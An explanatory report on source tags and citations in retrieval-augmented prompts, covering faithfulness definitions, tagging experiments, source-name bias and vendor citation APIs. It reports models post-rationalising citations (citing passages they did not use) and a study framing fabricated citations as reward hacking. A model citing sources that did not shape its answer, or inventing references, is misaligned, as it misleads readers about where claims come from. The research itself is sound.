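# Source tags and provenance labels in prompts for traceable language model answers

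## What source tags are and what a citation claims

A source tag is a label on a piece of evidence in a language model's prompt. Some authors call it a provenance label. The model can repeat the label in its answer to show where a claim comes from. The tag contains a source identifier, a string such as block1 that names one piece of evidence. A citation is the link that the model writes between a claim and an identifier. Developers use tags so that a reader can trace a claim back to a document and check it.

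### Answering from passages and answering from memory

Most systems of this kind use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, describe two stages. A search finds documents that match the user's question, and the model then writes an answer with those documents in its prompt. Users can also supply the evidence themselves, for example by pasting in a report and asking for a summary. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers on text generation with evidence and counted 126 approaches that draw on outside sources. The search comes before the answer in 58% of those approaches, the user provides the evidence in 20%, the system looks for evidence after writing the answer in 18%, and the model decides while writing whether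 to search in the remaining 4%.

Plain RAG produces no citations, as the survey points out. Somebody has to add them to the design. OpenAI's *Citation formatting*, a guide for developers, breaks the job into decisions about what the model may cite, how the prompt presents that material, what a citation looks like and what the instructions say about citing. Software then checks the result before the user sees it. A minimal prompt, built around two documents that Wallat and colleagues use as an example, could look like this:

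```
Answer the question from the sources below. After each claim, give
the identifier of the source that supports it, in square brackets.

<source id="block1">The capital of Germany is Berlin.</source>
<source id="block2">Berlin has the best night-life.</source>

Question: What is the capital of Germany?
```

A model that follows the instruction would write `The capital of Germany is Berlin [block1].`

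But almost any language model would still name Berlin if both sources were deleted. Training encodes many facts in a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and this store of facts is usually called parametric memory. A model in a RAG system can therefore draw its answer from parametric memory or from the sources in the prompt, and the prompt does not prevent it from using either.

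*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) notes that a model can produce identical text whether it takes a claim from the supplied passage or from memory, and argues that one has to look inside the model to find out which it did. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) gives a reason why even that is difficult. A model already assigns a high probability to a fact it has memorised, so adding a passage that repeats the fact changes little. Once the passage is in the prompt, claims from either source look alike in the model's output probabilities as well as in its text.

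A citation doesn't show where the model got its information, because the model writes the citation the same way it writes the rest of the answer. Van Dort and Heuss used a prompt with a single labelled document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and four rules, one of which is "Never cite information you didn't get from the document." This rule is about the source of the model's information, so a reader who has only the answer and the document can check whether the two agree, but not whether the model followed the rule.

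Vendors sometimes promise more than this. *Citations*, a documentation page from the database company MariaDB, describes a familiar design in which each passage goes to the model with an identifier such as "Source 1", and the model inserts a marker when it uses a source. MariaDB also tells customers there that citations "show exactly where an answer came from", but the design as described does not guarantee that precision.

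### Three ways to arrive at Berlin

Wallat and colleagues use a question about the German capital to distinguish between things a citation might mean. The question and the two documents are the ones in the prompt above, and the answer is always Berlin.

Suppose the model takes its answer from block1 and cites that block. The citation is correct because the document both supports the claim and is where the model got it.

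Now suppose the model answers from parametric memory, then finds that block1 agrees and cites it. The reader sees the same output as before. The citation is still correct because block1 states the same thing as the answer, but it is wrong about where the answer came from. Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalisation for answering without relying on a passage and then citing one that appears to fit.

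Post-rationalisation can also produce a citation that doesn't support the answer. A model that answers from memory and then looks for support in a shallow way, such as by matching words, may cite block2 because it contains the word "Berlin". Block2 is about night-life and contains nothing about which city is the capital, so a careful reader can at least catch this error.

From these cases Wallat and colleagues build a definition. Let *A* be the set of documents that the system retrieved as context, *s* a statement in the answer, and *c* the claim that the statement expresses. A citation that links *s* to a document *a* is faithful if

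1. *a* belongs to *A*, so the document was in the model's context;
2. *a* supports *c*;
3. *a* had a causal effect on *c*.

Most of the literature calls the second condition alone citation correctness, and this report calls it support. All three conditions hold when the model took Berlin from block1 and cited it. If Berlin came from the model's training and the model then cited block1, the third fails. If it came from training and the model cited block2, the second and third both fail. Wallat and colleagues include another case in a diagram of the same question, in which the model cites a document that influenced the answer but does not contain it, such as one that says Bonn is no longer the capital. That citation fails the definition because the document does not support the answer.

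The distinction between the statement *s* and the underlying claim *c* matters because models often attach a citation to a fragment. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same study, stated the conditions for the statement alone, and the published version applies them to the claim. In the system that the team tested, the cited spans had a median length of four tokens (words or pieces of words). In an answer about the world's biggest penguin, the cited fragment might be just "tallest", while the claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest in the world. A document can contain the fragment without supporting the claim, as Block2 contains "Berlin" without supporting the claim that "Berlin" expresses in the answer.

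The causal condition is the difficult one, and Wallat and colleagues admit that their definition is somewhat abstract, so they name two things that should be true of any faithful citation. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or draw it from another document or from memory. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should too. They tested only the second requirement, by planting phrases from the model's answers in other documents.

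The requirement about altered documents is hard to test. Suppose a model takes the answer Berlin from block1 and cites it faithfully. If block1 is then changed to say Munich, the model may still answer Berlin, this time from memory. An unchanged answer therefore does not prove that the model made no use of the original document. Wallat and colleagues considered a direct test impossible without a better view of the model's internal processes. Abbas and colleagues later made edits of this kind, using a behavioural definition in which a claim counts as coming from memory if it survives the edit. They concede that a model might use a passage and still give the same answer after the passage is changed.

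A post-rationalised citation, which points to a passage that did not produce the claim, can still lead the reader to support for it. If an answer says that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites block1, a reader who opens block1 will find that sentence there. Wallat and colleagues argue that in law and medicine the documents are often too complex for simple fact-checking to be adequate. They want users to be able to judge an answer by the credibility of its source, which makes sense only if the source shaped the answer. Abbas and colleagues go further and write that such a citation directs the reader to evidence "lacking confirmatory power". That seems too strong, because a reliable almanac that lists Berlin as the capital is evidence for the claim whatever happened inside the model. However, the reader cannot infer from a post-rationalised citation that the answer would have changed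 if the almanac had listed another city. This is a serious loss for an organisation that corrects its documents and expects the answers to follow, though it may not matter at all to someone checking a single fact.

Wallat and colleagues suggest that when a model answers from memory, it should either leave the citation out or cite "model memory" as the source. Either would conflict with common scoring practice, which rewards answers for having citations on as many statements as possible.

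### Evidence that agrees and evidence that caused

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) offers a related pair of terms for two things that different research communities called "attribution". Corroborative attribution, the sense used in work on citations, means finding a source that backs up an output. Contributive attribution, the sense used in work on training data, means finding the training examples that made the model produce the output.

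A corroborative test checks whether a source supports a piece of the answer. Strict versions require the same words, looser ones accept a valid paraphrase, and the loosest require only that the piece follow logically from the source. The result doesn't depend on which model wrote the answer, so the same sources would corroborate the same sentence if a different model had produced it.

A contributive test is about one particular model. It asks what would have happened if the source had been missing from that model's training data. The running example is the question "What is the diameter of the moon?", with the answer "3,475 kilometers". Take one document out of the training set, train the model again, and ask again. If the new model says "At least 3,000 kilometers", the document was contributive, because the new answer no longer implies the old one. If the new model says "3,475,000 meters",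 the document was not contributive: the wording has changed and the content has not. (This is the version of the test that looks at meaning. Existing methods mostly measure a change in the model's prediction error, which can move while the meaning stays put.)

In this original form, contributive attribution covers only training sources. Abbas and colleagues apply the terms to passages in a prompt, asking whether the model would have made the claim if given a different passage. The extension is natural and much easier to test, since changing a prompt requires no retraining. But it obscures the role of training sources when a model answers from memory. When a model recalls Berlin and cites block1, the answer still has contributive sources in the older sense, namely whatever texts the model learned about Germany from during training. Block1 corroborates the answer, but no tag in the prompt points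 to the texts that produced it.

A faithful citation in the sense of Wallat and colleagues has to be corroborative and contributive at once.

### Citations written with the answer and citations added afterwards

Whether a citation could even in principle show what the model used depends on when the system adds it. Wallat and colleagues compare several designs. In the simplest, the model answers without documents, and a search then looks for texts that support the answer. In another, the model sees retrieved documents but writes its answer without citations, and a second, independent search supplies them. The prompt shown earlier uses a different design, in which the model writes the answer and citations together.

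Wallat and colleagues call citations from a search that runs after the answer is written "unfaithful to the model by design". The search looks for passages that resemble or support the finished text, with no information about how the model produced it. It may return a document that was never in the model's context, which breaks the first condition of the definition. If it returns a document that the model did rely on, it chose that document because it agrees with the answer, and would have chosen it even if the model had recalled the answer from memory. Abbas and colleagues point out that citations selected this way agree with the answer by construction, so a test for support will pass whether or not the answer came from the cited document.

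This applies to citations found by searching. *C²-Cite* (2026), which presents a method for training models to cite as they write, also describes another family of after-the-fact methods. These trace sources through signals inside the model, such as its hidden states (the intermediate numbers it computes) or attention patterns. They have access to the process that produced the answer, but that doesn't guarantee they interpret it correctly.

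A later search for sources can still be useful. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared four methods of each type on four datasets, running nearly all the methods on the same model with 8 billion parameters. They measured coverage (the share of the reference citations that appeared in the response) and correctness (a score that combines precision and recall against those references).

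| Dataset and measure | Citations written with the answer | Citations added afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE (open questions), coverage | 37% | 75% |
| ALCE, correctness | 21% | 42% |
| FEVER (claims to verify), coverage | 27% | 74% |
| FEVER, correctness | 94% | 75% |

The ALCE rows compare the most elaborate method of each type. Human raters also found that the evidence supported every claim in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards, against 69% with citations written alongside. Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations afterwards by default for high-stakes uses, and writing them alongside when precision is critical, as in strict claim verification. That is reasonable advice for someone who wants plenty of evidence to check. But these measures all compare citations with reference lists or with the text of the claims. None measures what the model used, so the higher scores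 are no reason to think that citations added afterwards are a better guide to where an answer came from.

Some useful tools rely only on matching claims to sources. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that splits a model's answer and a set of scientific papers into individual claims and matches them. It flags claims in the answer that no paper supports and claims in the papers that the answer left out. In a study with 26 researchers, participants trusted the model less with this interface than with ordinary source citations, but they relied on the model's text about as much. The matching exposes unsupported claims well enough, but a link shows only that two texts agree, so a claim the model produced from its training data would get the same link as one it took from the paper.

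When a model writes a citation together with its answer, it has the passages in its context, so the citation could reflect their influence on the answer, but this is not guaranteed. Van Dort and Heuss looked for that connection inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by swapping internal signals between runs with a relevant document and runs with an irrelevant one. They reasoned that if citing depended on having drawn the answer from the document, the model's internal representation of the answer should be among the strongest influences on the decision to cite. It was not, and they conclude that the process that generates the citation can run in parallel to the one that generates the answer. The study tested only one fairly small model with a single document in its prompt. It also did not trace the components that produce the answer, so the two processes may overlap more than "parallel" suggests.

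## What tags and named sources change in a model's answers

A tag gives a model something to cite. It might also change the answer itself, for instance by making the model less likely to invent things. An early experiment reported a very large effect of this kind.

### Random tags after every sentence

Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2023), in *Trapping LLM "Hallucinations" Using Tagged Context Prompts*, wanted to stop models from making up facts and references, a failure usually called hallucination. For evidence they used Wikipedia summaries on six topics, among them France, chess and the continents. They added sections of Feldman's own book on computational sociology, which came out in May 2023, too late for the models to have trained on it. A program then put a random four-digit tag at the end of each sentence:

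```
...fill the same needs as belonging to a cult(source 3626).
```

Every question ended with the instruction "Provide details and include sources in the answer." The team put the questions to seven OpenAI models, from curie-instruct-beta to GPT-4, and collected 3,430 prompt-response pairs. In 1,715 of these, the model got no context. In the other 1,715, the team paired every question with every context, so 245 prompts had relevant context and 1,470 had irrelevant context, such as a chess question with a text about continents.

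To measure hallucination, the team counted the web addresses in the answers and classed an address as bad if its page didn't load within two seconds. Without context, the models produced 2,445 addresses, of which 1,605 were bad. With tagged context, they produced 48, of which 36 were bad. The team also found that 244 of the 245 answers given relevant context repeated at least one tag. With the wrong context, one answer did.

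The abstract gives the method's effectiveness as 98.88%, but the body of the paper gives 99.88%. Nothing in the paper produces 98.88%, so it is probably a misprint. The 99.88% figure comes from comparing 1,605 bad addresses without context with two tag failures with context. (Two failures in 1,715 context prompts also works out at 99.88%.) A bad address and a missing tag are different errors, so this comparison doesn't mean much. The number of bad addresses fell from 1,605 without context to 36 with it, a drop of 97.8%.

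Even this number overstates the method's benefit, because six in seven of the context prompts had the wrong context, and the models mostly replied that the context did not match the question. Such replies contain no false links, but they also contain no answer, even to a question as easy as the capital of France. Of the few links the models still gave, 75% were bad, compared with 66% without context.

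The baseline is also a problem because its prompt asked for sources without supplying any. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) measured the effect of such a request by putting 900 questions about case law, science and medicine to twelve open models and changing only the prompt. For models with post-training (the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions), asking for at least two academic citations raised the estimated share of answers with a fabricated or unsuitable citation from 34.18% to 73.70%. That rate was 28.4 percentage points higher than with a prompt that asked for an equally long answer without mentioning sources, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. Feldman and colleagues used different models, but the result suggests that the instruction to give sources caused many of the 1,605 bad addresses.

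Asking for sources matters much less in products that search the web anyway. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers to mental health questions, found that adding "List your Sources." raised the average number of citations only from 16.6 to 19.9, and ChatGPT accounted for almost all of the increase.

The most serious flaw in the tagging experiment is that it didn't test the same context without tags. Feldman and colleagues only compared questions without context to questions with tagged context. They attribute the fall in bad addresses to the context in one section and to the tags in the next, based on the same responses. The design therefore doesn't support their conclusion that "Adding tags reduces hallucinations by nearly 100%." The tags may have helped, perhaps because a model that has to name a source can copy a tag instead of inventing a link, but this experiment can't separate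 their effect from that of the context.

Feldman and colleagues also did not check whether the tagged sentences supported the claims. They counted an answer as correct if it repeated one supplied tag, so an answer that names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a sentence about its nightlife would pass. They also report that when the prompt told the model to disregard the context and write a poem about kittens, the model reliably attached genuine tags to the verses, as in "In the land of softest purr (source 4550)", even though the context had nothing to do with kittens.

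The one wrong-context answer that repeated tags shows the opposite problem, because the scoring treated a reasonable reply as a failure. When asked how the queen moves in chess, GPT-4 replied that the context did not contain this information, described what the context was about, and listed sixteen of its tags.

Counting citations has also misled people about newer systems. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six chatbots instructed to cite their sources. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and was right in 85.0%, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources in 84.7% and was right in 93.7%. Across all six, the rank correlation between citation rate and accuracy was 0.31, which is not statistically significant, though with six systems a correlation would have to be very strong to reach significance.

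Feldman and colleagues showed that even the weaker models of 2023 nearly always copied an arbitrary identifier when the prompt asked for sources and the context was relevant. A model is unlikely to guess a random four-digit tag correctly, so software can catch invented tags by looking each one up.

### The same evidence with and without labels

*Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) includes a side experiment that isolates the effect of source labels by removing them while keeping the evidence the same. The paper's method deals with conflicts between a model's memory and retrieved passages. The model first writes a passage from memory about the question. This passage is added to the prompt with ten retrieved passages, and each is labelled as either the model's own memory or external retrieval. The model then groups passages that agree, proposes an answer for each group and picks the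 most reliable one.

In one example, the question is who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The model's own passage named Zachary Levi, and one retrieved passage was grouped with it. Four other retrieved passages named Jason Lee. The model assigned 95% confidence to Lee and 25% to Levi, and flagged a conflict between its memory and the external sources. Without labels, it could still have counted the passages, but it could not have identified one of the Levi passages as its own.

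Removing the labels made little difference to accuracy:

| Question set | With labels | Without labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (general) | 50.2% | 48.1% | +2.1 |
| TriviaQA (general) | 81.6% | 82.3% | -0.7 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 58.0% | 57.7% | +0.3 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 40.5% | 39.9% | +0.6 |
| Overall | 59.2% | 58.6% | +0.6 |

There were 1,042 questions, so the overall gain is about six more correct answers. Wang and colleagues say they ran their analyses on Claude, but the scores with labels are identical to those for Gemini 1.5 Pro in their main results. On Gemini, the full method beat ordinary RAG by 5.5 points, so most of its advantage must come from something other than the labels.

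Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, singles out this comparison because it isolates the effect of the labels better than comparing two complete systems would. Huang adds that, given the uneven results, it is unclear when a model can use such labels to recognise an authoritative passage. That seems right, and six questions are too few to show that the labels helped at all. The labels were also very coarse, since they distinguished memory from retrieval but, unlike block1 and block2, did not distinguish retrieved passages from one another.

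Some tags mark what a text mentions instead of where it came from. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (Pal, Hovsepian and colleagues, 2025) uses them to help models find information in long texts. A program cuts a text into chunks and wraps a chunk in a tag such as `<Person>` if it mentions something of that type. The prompt includes definitions of the types and an instruction to pay attention to the tagged parts. The experiment includes the comparison that Feldman and colleagues left out.

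The main test hides one relevant sentence in a mass of unrelated text. The question shares no keywords with it, so the model can't simply match words. For example, the sentence might be about Yuki living next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. With texts of 32,000 tokens, the two Claude models had these accuracies:

| Prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
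|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 32.67% | 45.56% |
| Plain text, with tag definitions | 36.45% | 49.93% |
| Text tagged by standard software, with definitions | 34.63% | 47.88% |
| Text tagged using the test's own keywords, with definitions | 38.50% | 52.39% |

In their abstract, Pal and colleagues claim an improvement of "up to 17%", which is a relative gain, from 32.67% to 38.5%, or just under six percentage points. It also depends on tags they derived from the keywords the test uses to define its hidden sentences, so the tags reflected advance knowledge of what kinds of things would matter. They call this "privileged information", and a developer with ordinary documents would not have it. With tags from standard software, both models did worse than with definitions and no tags.

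The abstract's other figure is a 2.9% gain on questions that require combining facts from different parts of a novel. This gain is also relative, from 48.71% to 50.12% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it comes from a prompt with definitions only. So at least part of the apparent effect of tagging comes from telling the model what to look for. Any test of source tags has the same problem, because the tags usually come with extra instructions.

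### Labels that name a source

Unlike an identifier such as block5, a name such as "Civil Registry" indicates how reliable a passage is, or at least a model may treat it that way. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested this in *Whose Facts Win?*, using invented people, places and sources so that the models could not rely on memory. Each prompt had two tables that disagreed on one fact, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between answers A and B. The team ran 7,440 such pairs through 13 open models, in both orders, because models tend to favour one position.

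Their measure is the change in the probability of answer A when the sources appear:

```
source preference = P(A | tables with sources) - P(A | tables without sources)
```

If a model gives answer A a probability of 50% without sources, and 70% when A comes from a government agency and answer B from a social media user, its preference for the agency is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the 50% removes any bias toward A that the model already had without sources.

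In tests by Schuster and colleagues, all 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one marked "No source available". Among named sources, the models overall ranked government first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. The prompts gave no way to tell which table was right, yet when the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models still chose a table most of the time.

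This is much stronger evidence that labels change answers than the six questions in *Astute RAG*. However, "No source available" is itself a rather damning label, so the preference for named sources may be partly a reaction to that phrase. The comparisons between two named sources don't have this problem.

Repetition mattered more than the source's name. When Schuster and colleagues showed models the same table twice, both times under the same social media user, every model came to prefer it to the government table, with an average shift of about 30 points, even though the second copy added no evidence. When they instead put two social media users in the heading of a single table, the shift was only about 6 points and the models still preferred the government table. A RAG search often returns several copies of one article, and merging them into one block that lists all its sources should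 bias the answer less than leaving each copy in the prompt with its own tag. An instruction to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

A named source can also pull a model towards a plainly wrong answer. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) studied prompts that attribute a wrong answer to a source. The researchers found a pattern in the models' hidden states that corresponded to the attribution, and removed it. When the attribution was in a retrieved document, removing the pattern cut the rate of wrong answers by 22.5 to 31.2 percentage points across four model families. These figures come from the best settings in a larger search, so a typical effect would be smaller. Still, the result means that the attribution affected the answer through a signal that can be located and removed, which a change in the output alone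 would not show.

Some labels have little effect on a model's answers. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) gave models a proposed answer and changed only the line naming its author. Models rated the answer slightly higher when it was labeled as their own than when it was labeled as another assistant's. But when the answer was wrong, they corrected it in every trial, with about 1,000 trials per label. So a label can affect how a model rates a text without affecting whether it corrects an error. Perhaps "another assistant" carries too little authority to make a difference, unlike a government agency.

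### Naming a source without supplying its text

A prompt can also name a source without including its text. In *According to*, Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) added phrases such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to questions and gave the models no documents. The models had to answer from parametric memory, and the phrases were meant to get them to recall text from a trusted source.

To see whether this worked, they invented a measure called QUIP-Score, short for Quoted Information Precision. It takes every string of 25 consecutive characters in the answer, about five words, and checks whether that exact string occurs in a chosen body of text:

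```
               25-character strings in the answer that occur in the corpus
QUIP-Score  =  -----------------------------------------------------------
                        all 25-character strings in the answer
```

The score is the share of an answer's 25-character strings that occur in Wikipedia. An answer of 200 characters contains 176 such strings, counting overlaps, so if 88 of them occur in Wikipedia, the score is 50%. Storing every string from Wikipedia with its count would take an estimated 1.5 terabytes of memory, so the score uses a compact index that records only whether a string is present. Wikipedia pages scored 99.9%, and random documents from a large training collection scored 17.0%. Paraphrases don't count toward the score, so it is a lower limit on how much of an answer comes from Wikipedia.

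The wording of the request had a clear effect on ChatGPT's answers to Natural Questions:

| Instruction added to the question | QUIP-Score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 32.9% |
| Use only information attributable to Wikipedia | 37.0% | 33.9% |
| Answer according to Wikipedia | 34.3% | 34.8% |
| Claim to have found a direct quote on Wikipedia | 33.8% | 27.6% |
| Use no information from Wikipedia | 32.0% | 32.0% |
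| Use information from GitHub | 28.2% | 32.4% |
| Use information from Reddit | 26.5% | 31.6% |

The last three rows reverse the effect, which rules out the possibility that any extra sentence in the prompt would raise the score. Oddly, telling the model to avoid Wikipedia lowered quoting by less than one point, while asking for Reddit lowered it by more than six. A source's name probably works partly as a description of a style. A model that writes like Reddit will produce fewer sentences that look like an encyclopedia, whereas telling it to avoid Wikipedia gives it no other style to adopt.

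Across the other models, the best Wikipedia prompt raised QUIP-Scores by 5% to 105% in relative terms. The gains depended on model size, and small models quoted no more than before, or even less. Naming other sources also worked. With ChatGPT, naming PubMed, a database of medical research, raised the score on one set of medical questions from 54.1% to 59.6%. Naming the US tax code raised the score on a set of tax cases from 4.4% to 13.3%, and correct answers rose from 52% to 55%.

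Weller and colleagues checked a sample of answers by hand and found hallucinations in 20% of those with quoting scores below 25%, but in only 6% of those with scores above 75%. More quoting can also come with lower accuracy. In the table above, the prompt that claimed to have found a direct quote raised the quoting score by a point and lowered accuracy by more than five points. A model can quote a real sentence that doesn't answer the question. Asked to complete Smokey Bear's slogan about what "only you" can do, one model wrongly answered "remember", but its explanation matched Wikipedia better than the one it gave without the prompt.

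A high QUIP-Score shows that the words occur in the corpus, so the score is a strict corroborative test in Worledge and colleagues' terms. It doesn't show where the model learned a sentence, because many websites copy Wikipedia. An "according to" prompt also produces no citation that a reader could follow to a particular page. Naboulsi's results suggest that a model required to supply references without documents in the prompt will often invent them, so asking for the content of a well-known source seems safer than asking for a citation to it.

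### Identifiers in the training data

A more ambitious approach is to put identifiers into the training documents, so that a model can cite the sources of what it learned in training. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, trained a small model on invented biographical facts with an identifier after every sentence, much as Feldman and colleagues had done in prompts. On documents left out of its citation training, the model ranked the right one first for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly. Each fact occurred in only one document, so the document that supported an answer was also the one the model had learned it from. This is seldom true of real text. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, used real documents from Wikipedia, the web and scientific papers, where facts recur and answers often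 paraphrase or combine them. Adding a title to the end of each document was not enough. Extra training questions that linked facts to titles in both directions improved citation precision by up to 30.2 percentage points over adding titles alone.

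## How evidence is labelled and citations are written

Few developers can put identifiers into a model's training data, so most put them in the prompt and use software to process the citations the model returns.

### From two passages to a rendered citation

Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant about the rules on working from home. A search returns one paragraph from the staff handbook and one from the expenses policy:

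```
Staff may work from home three days a week. A manager can
approve extra days.

The company buys one monitor for each home office.
```

The developer first chooses the citable unit, the piece of evidence that one identifier stands for. OpenAI compares three options in its guide. A whole document is the simplest, but the reader has to search it for the relevant part. A range of lines shows the exact supporting text but is harder for the model to cite. A block, such as a paragraph or a retrieved chunk, is a compromise between the two, and OpenAI recommends it for most systems. In this example, each paragraph is a block.

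Each block then gets an identifier. OpenAI advises keeping the same identifier for the same source across runs. Numbering search results by position doesn't follow this advice, because block1 will refer to a different source if the next search returns the expenses policy first. This does no harm within a single answer, but an application that saves its answers must also save which source each identifier referred to.

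The prompt presents the blocks with their identifiers and any useful metadata:

```
<source id="block1" title="Staff handbook" updated="2026-03-01">
[L1] Staff may work from home three days a week.
[L2] A manager can approve extra days.
</source>
<source id="block2" title="Expenses policy" updated="2025-11-12">
[L1] The company buys one monitor for each home office.
</source>
```

It also needs rules for citing. OpenAI's checklist covers the exact syntax, where citations go, when to cite, how to cite several sources at once, which formats to forbid and what to do when support is missing. A short version for this example might be:

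```
After each sentence that a source supports, write [cite|ID].
If two sources support the sentence, write two markers.
Use only IDs that appear above.
If the sources leave part of the question open, mention that.
```

The model might then write:

```
You can work from home three days a week. [cite|block1] The company will also buy you a monitor. [cite|block2]
```

Next, a parser finds the markers. OpenAI provides one that returns the source identifiers in each marker, any locator, and the marker's position in the answer. Adapted to the square brackets used here, it would return:

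```
source_ids=["block1"]  locator=None  start=42  end=55
source_ids=["block2"]  locator=None  start=97  end=110
```

The parser accepts any identifier made of letters, digits, underscores and hyphens, so it would accept block7 as well as block1. It receives the answer but not the list of supplied sources, so detecting an invented identifier requires a separate lookup.

*Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) describes a strict version of that lookup, called a closed-world policy. The assistant keeps a table of the evidence it has gathered in the session. It converts each source's DOI, ISBN or web address to a standard identifier, matches the citations in the draft answer to these identifiers, and rejects any citation that isn't in the table. If a check fails, the assistant goes back once to the step where it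 judges relevance or declines to answer.

In the handbook example both identifiers pass, and the application can replace the markers with numbered notes:

```
You can work from home three days a week.[1] The company will
also buy you a monitor.[2]

[1] Staff handbook, updated 1 March 2026, line 1
[2] Expenses policy, updated 12 November 2025, line 1
```

The model cited block1 without giving a line, so the application had to find line 1 itself, for example by choosing the line that shares the most words with the sentence. This choice is a guess, so the application can highlight the wrong line even when the model cited the right block.

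### Identifiers, locators and familiar markers

OpenAI recommends that the model write the source identifier and the application work out the locator, which narrows the citation to particular lines. It warns that mixing the two too early tends to cause formatting errors. But its guide includes a prompt for developers who want the model to write line ranges itself, with a locator such as L8-L13 as an extra field in the marker.

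The markers that OpenAI recommends have the same structure as `[cite|block1]`, but replace the brackets and the bar with three characters from a part of Unicode reserved for private use. OpenAI chose these markers because they closely match the ones in its models' training. Another advantage is that ordinary documents almost never contain them. Square brackets are riskier because a passage copied from Wikipedia may contain many bracketed numbers, which a parser could mistake for citations.

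OpenAI's identifiers for evidence from a search tool look like turn0file1. The first number is the index of the tool call, starting from zero, and the last part identifies one result from that call. For text the developer puts directly in the prompt, a simpler identifier such as block5 is enough.

The guide's sample prompts differ on where the model should place citations, with one using the end of the paragraph and others the end of the supported sentence. Placing them after each sentence is better for tracing claims, because a paragraph often contains several. The samples also differ on whether two sources share a marker or get one each, so a parser should handle both.

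OpenAI cautions that custom or unfamiliar formats lead to more citation errors, particularly at low reasoning effort, when the model is less able to correct a formatting mistake, and on complex tasks, which use most of its reasoning. The advice is plausible because OpenAI trained the models, but its guide gives no error rates.

There is little independent evidence on identifiers. No controlled study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared formats such as block5, turn0file5 and a random number. Models copied the random tags in Feldman and colleagues' experiment easily enough, but the team didn't test any other kind.

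Without a study comparing kinds of identifier, the best argument for choosing one over another is that it lets software catch more errors. Suppose a prompt contains ten blocks, numbered 1 to 10, and the model writes block5 when it should have written block4. The lookup succeeds and the reader gets the wrong passage. With random four-digit tags, a wrong digit would almost always make the lookup fail. But random tags don't help if the model accurately copies the tag of the wrong block, and they are harder for a person to read.

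### Quotations copied by software

Some applications show the reader a quotation as well as a source. A model that retypes a passage may change a word, so Anthropic's API has a feature that uses software to copy the quotation. According to the feature's documentation, *Citations*, the API first splits plain text and PDFs into sentences. Anthropic's model, Claude, can then refer to one sentence or several in a row. Software converts the reference to a location in the document and copies the text there.

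If the handbook paragraph were a plain text document, the result would look roughly like this:

```
text:              You can work from home three days a week
cited_text:        "Staff may work from home three days a week. "
document_index:    0
start_char_index:  0
end_char_index:    44
```

The positions are character offsets in the source document, counted from zero, and the end position is that of the first character after the quotation. For PDFs, the API gives page numbers instead. Developers who want larger or smaller units can supply their own blocks. The API leaves these unchanged and cites them by block number.

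A quotation produced this way is verbatim and uses no output tokens, because the software copies the text instead of the model generating it. But the quotation may not support the claim. If Claude pointed to the sentence about monitors after a claim about working days, the software would still copy that sentence exactly.

Anthropic also lets developers attach a title and a context field to each document. Claude reads both but can't cite either. The context field in Anthropic's example contains the sentence "This is a trustworthy document." Such a remark could affect an answer, given how much source names affected the models that Schuster and colleagues tested, and no citation would show its influence. If the handbook's date is only in the context field, Claude can answer that the rule dates from March 2026 but can't cite anything for the date. Developers who expect questions about dates should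 put them in the document's text.

Anthropic warns that when a prompt asks for nothing but JSON, a structured data format that programs can read easily, the request succeeds but the response may contain few or no citations. A program that only checks for valid JSON won't detect this. Anthropic recommends asking for one line per field, in the form `field: value`, and converting the lines to structured data afterwards. Even then, it tells developers to check that every field has a value and at least one citation, since the API guarantees neither.

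Anthropic (2025) reported at launch that Claude's built-in citations beat most custom designs in its internal tests, with recall up to 15% higher. The announcement also quotes the head of Endex, which makes software for financial firms, as saying that "source hallucinations and formatting issues" fell from 10% to 0%. The 15% is the top of a range. The Endex figure combines two kinds of error, and the announcement doesn't give the number of responses behind it. One would expect formatting errors to fall when software takes over the formatting. Neither figure measures how often the cited sentences supported the claims.

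Like MariaDB, Anthropic promises more than its design guarantees when it offers references to the exact passages that Claude "uses to generate responses".

### Citing during the answer or after it

Cohere's API attaches each citation to a span of the answer. In Cohere's *RAG Citations*, a citation contains the span's start and end positions, its text and a list of sources. Anthropic's citations instead give positions in the source document. In Cohere's example about where the tallest penguins live, one citation covers just the word "Antarctica" and points to a one-sentence passage about penguin habitats.

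A Cohere citation marks the exact words of the answer that it covers but gives the whole passage as the source, so longer passages leave the reader more to check. *Documents and Citations* recommends passages of 300 words or less. Developers can choose their own identifiers or let the API assign doc:0, doc:1 and so on. The API passes every field to the model, including titles and dates.

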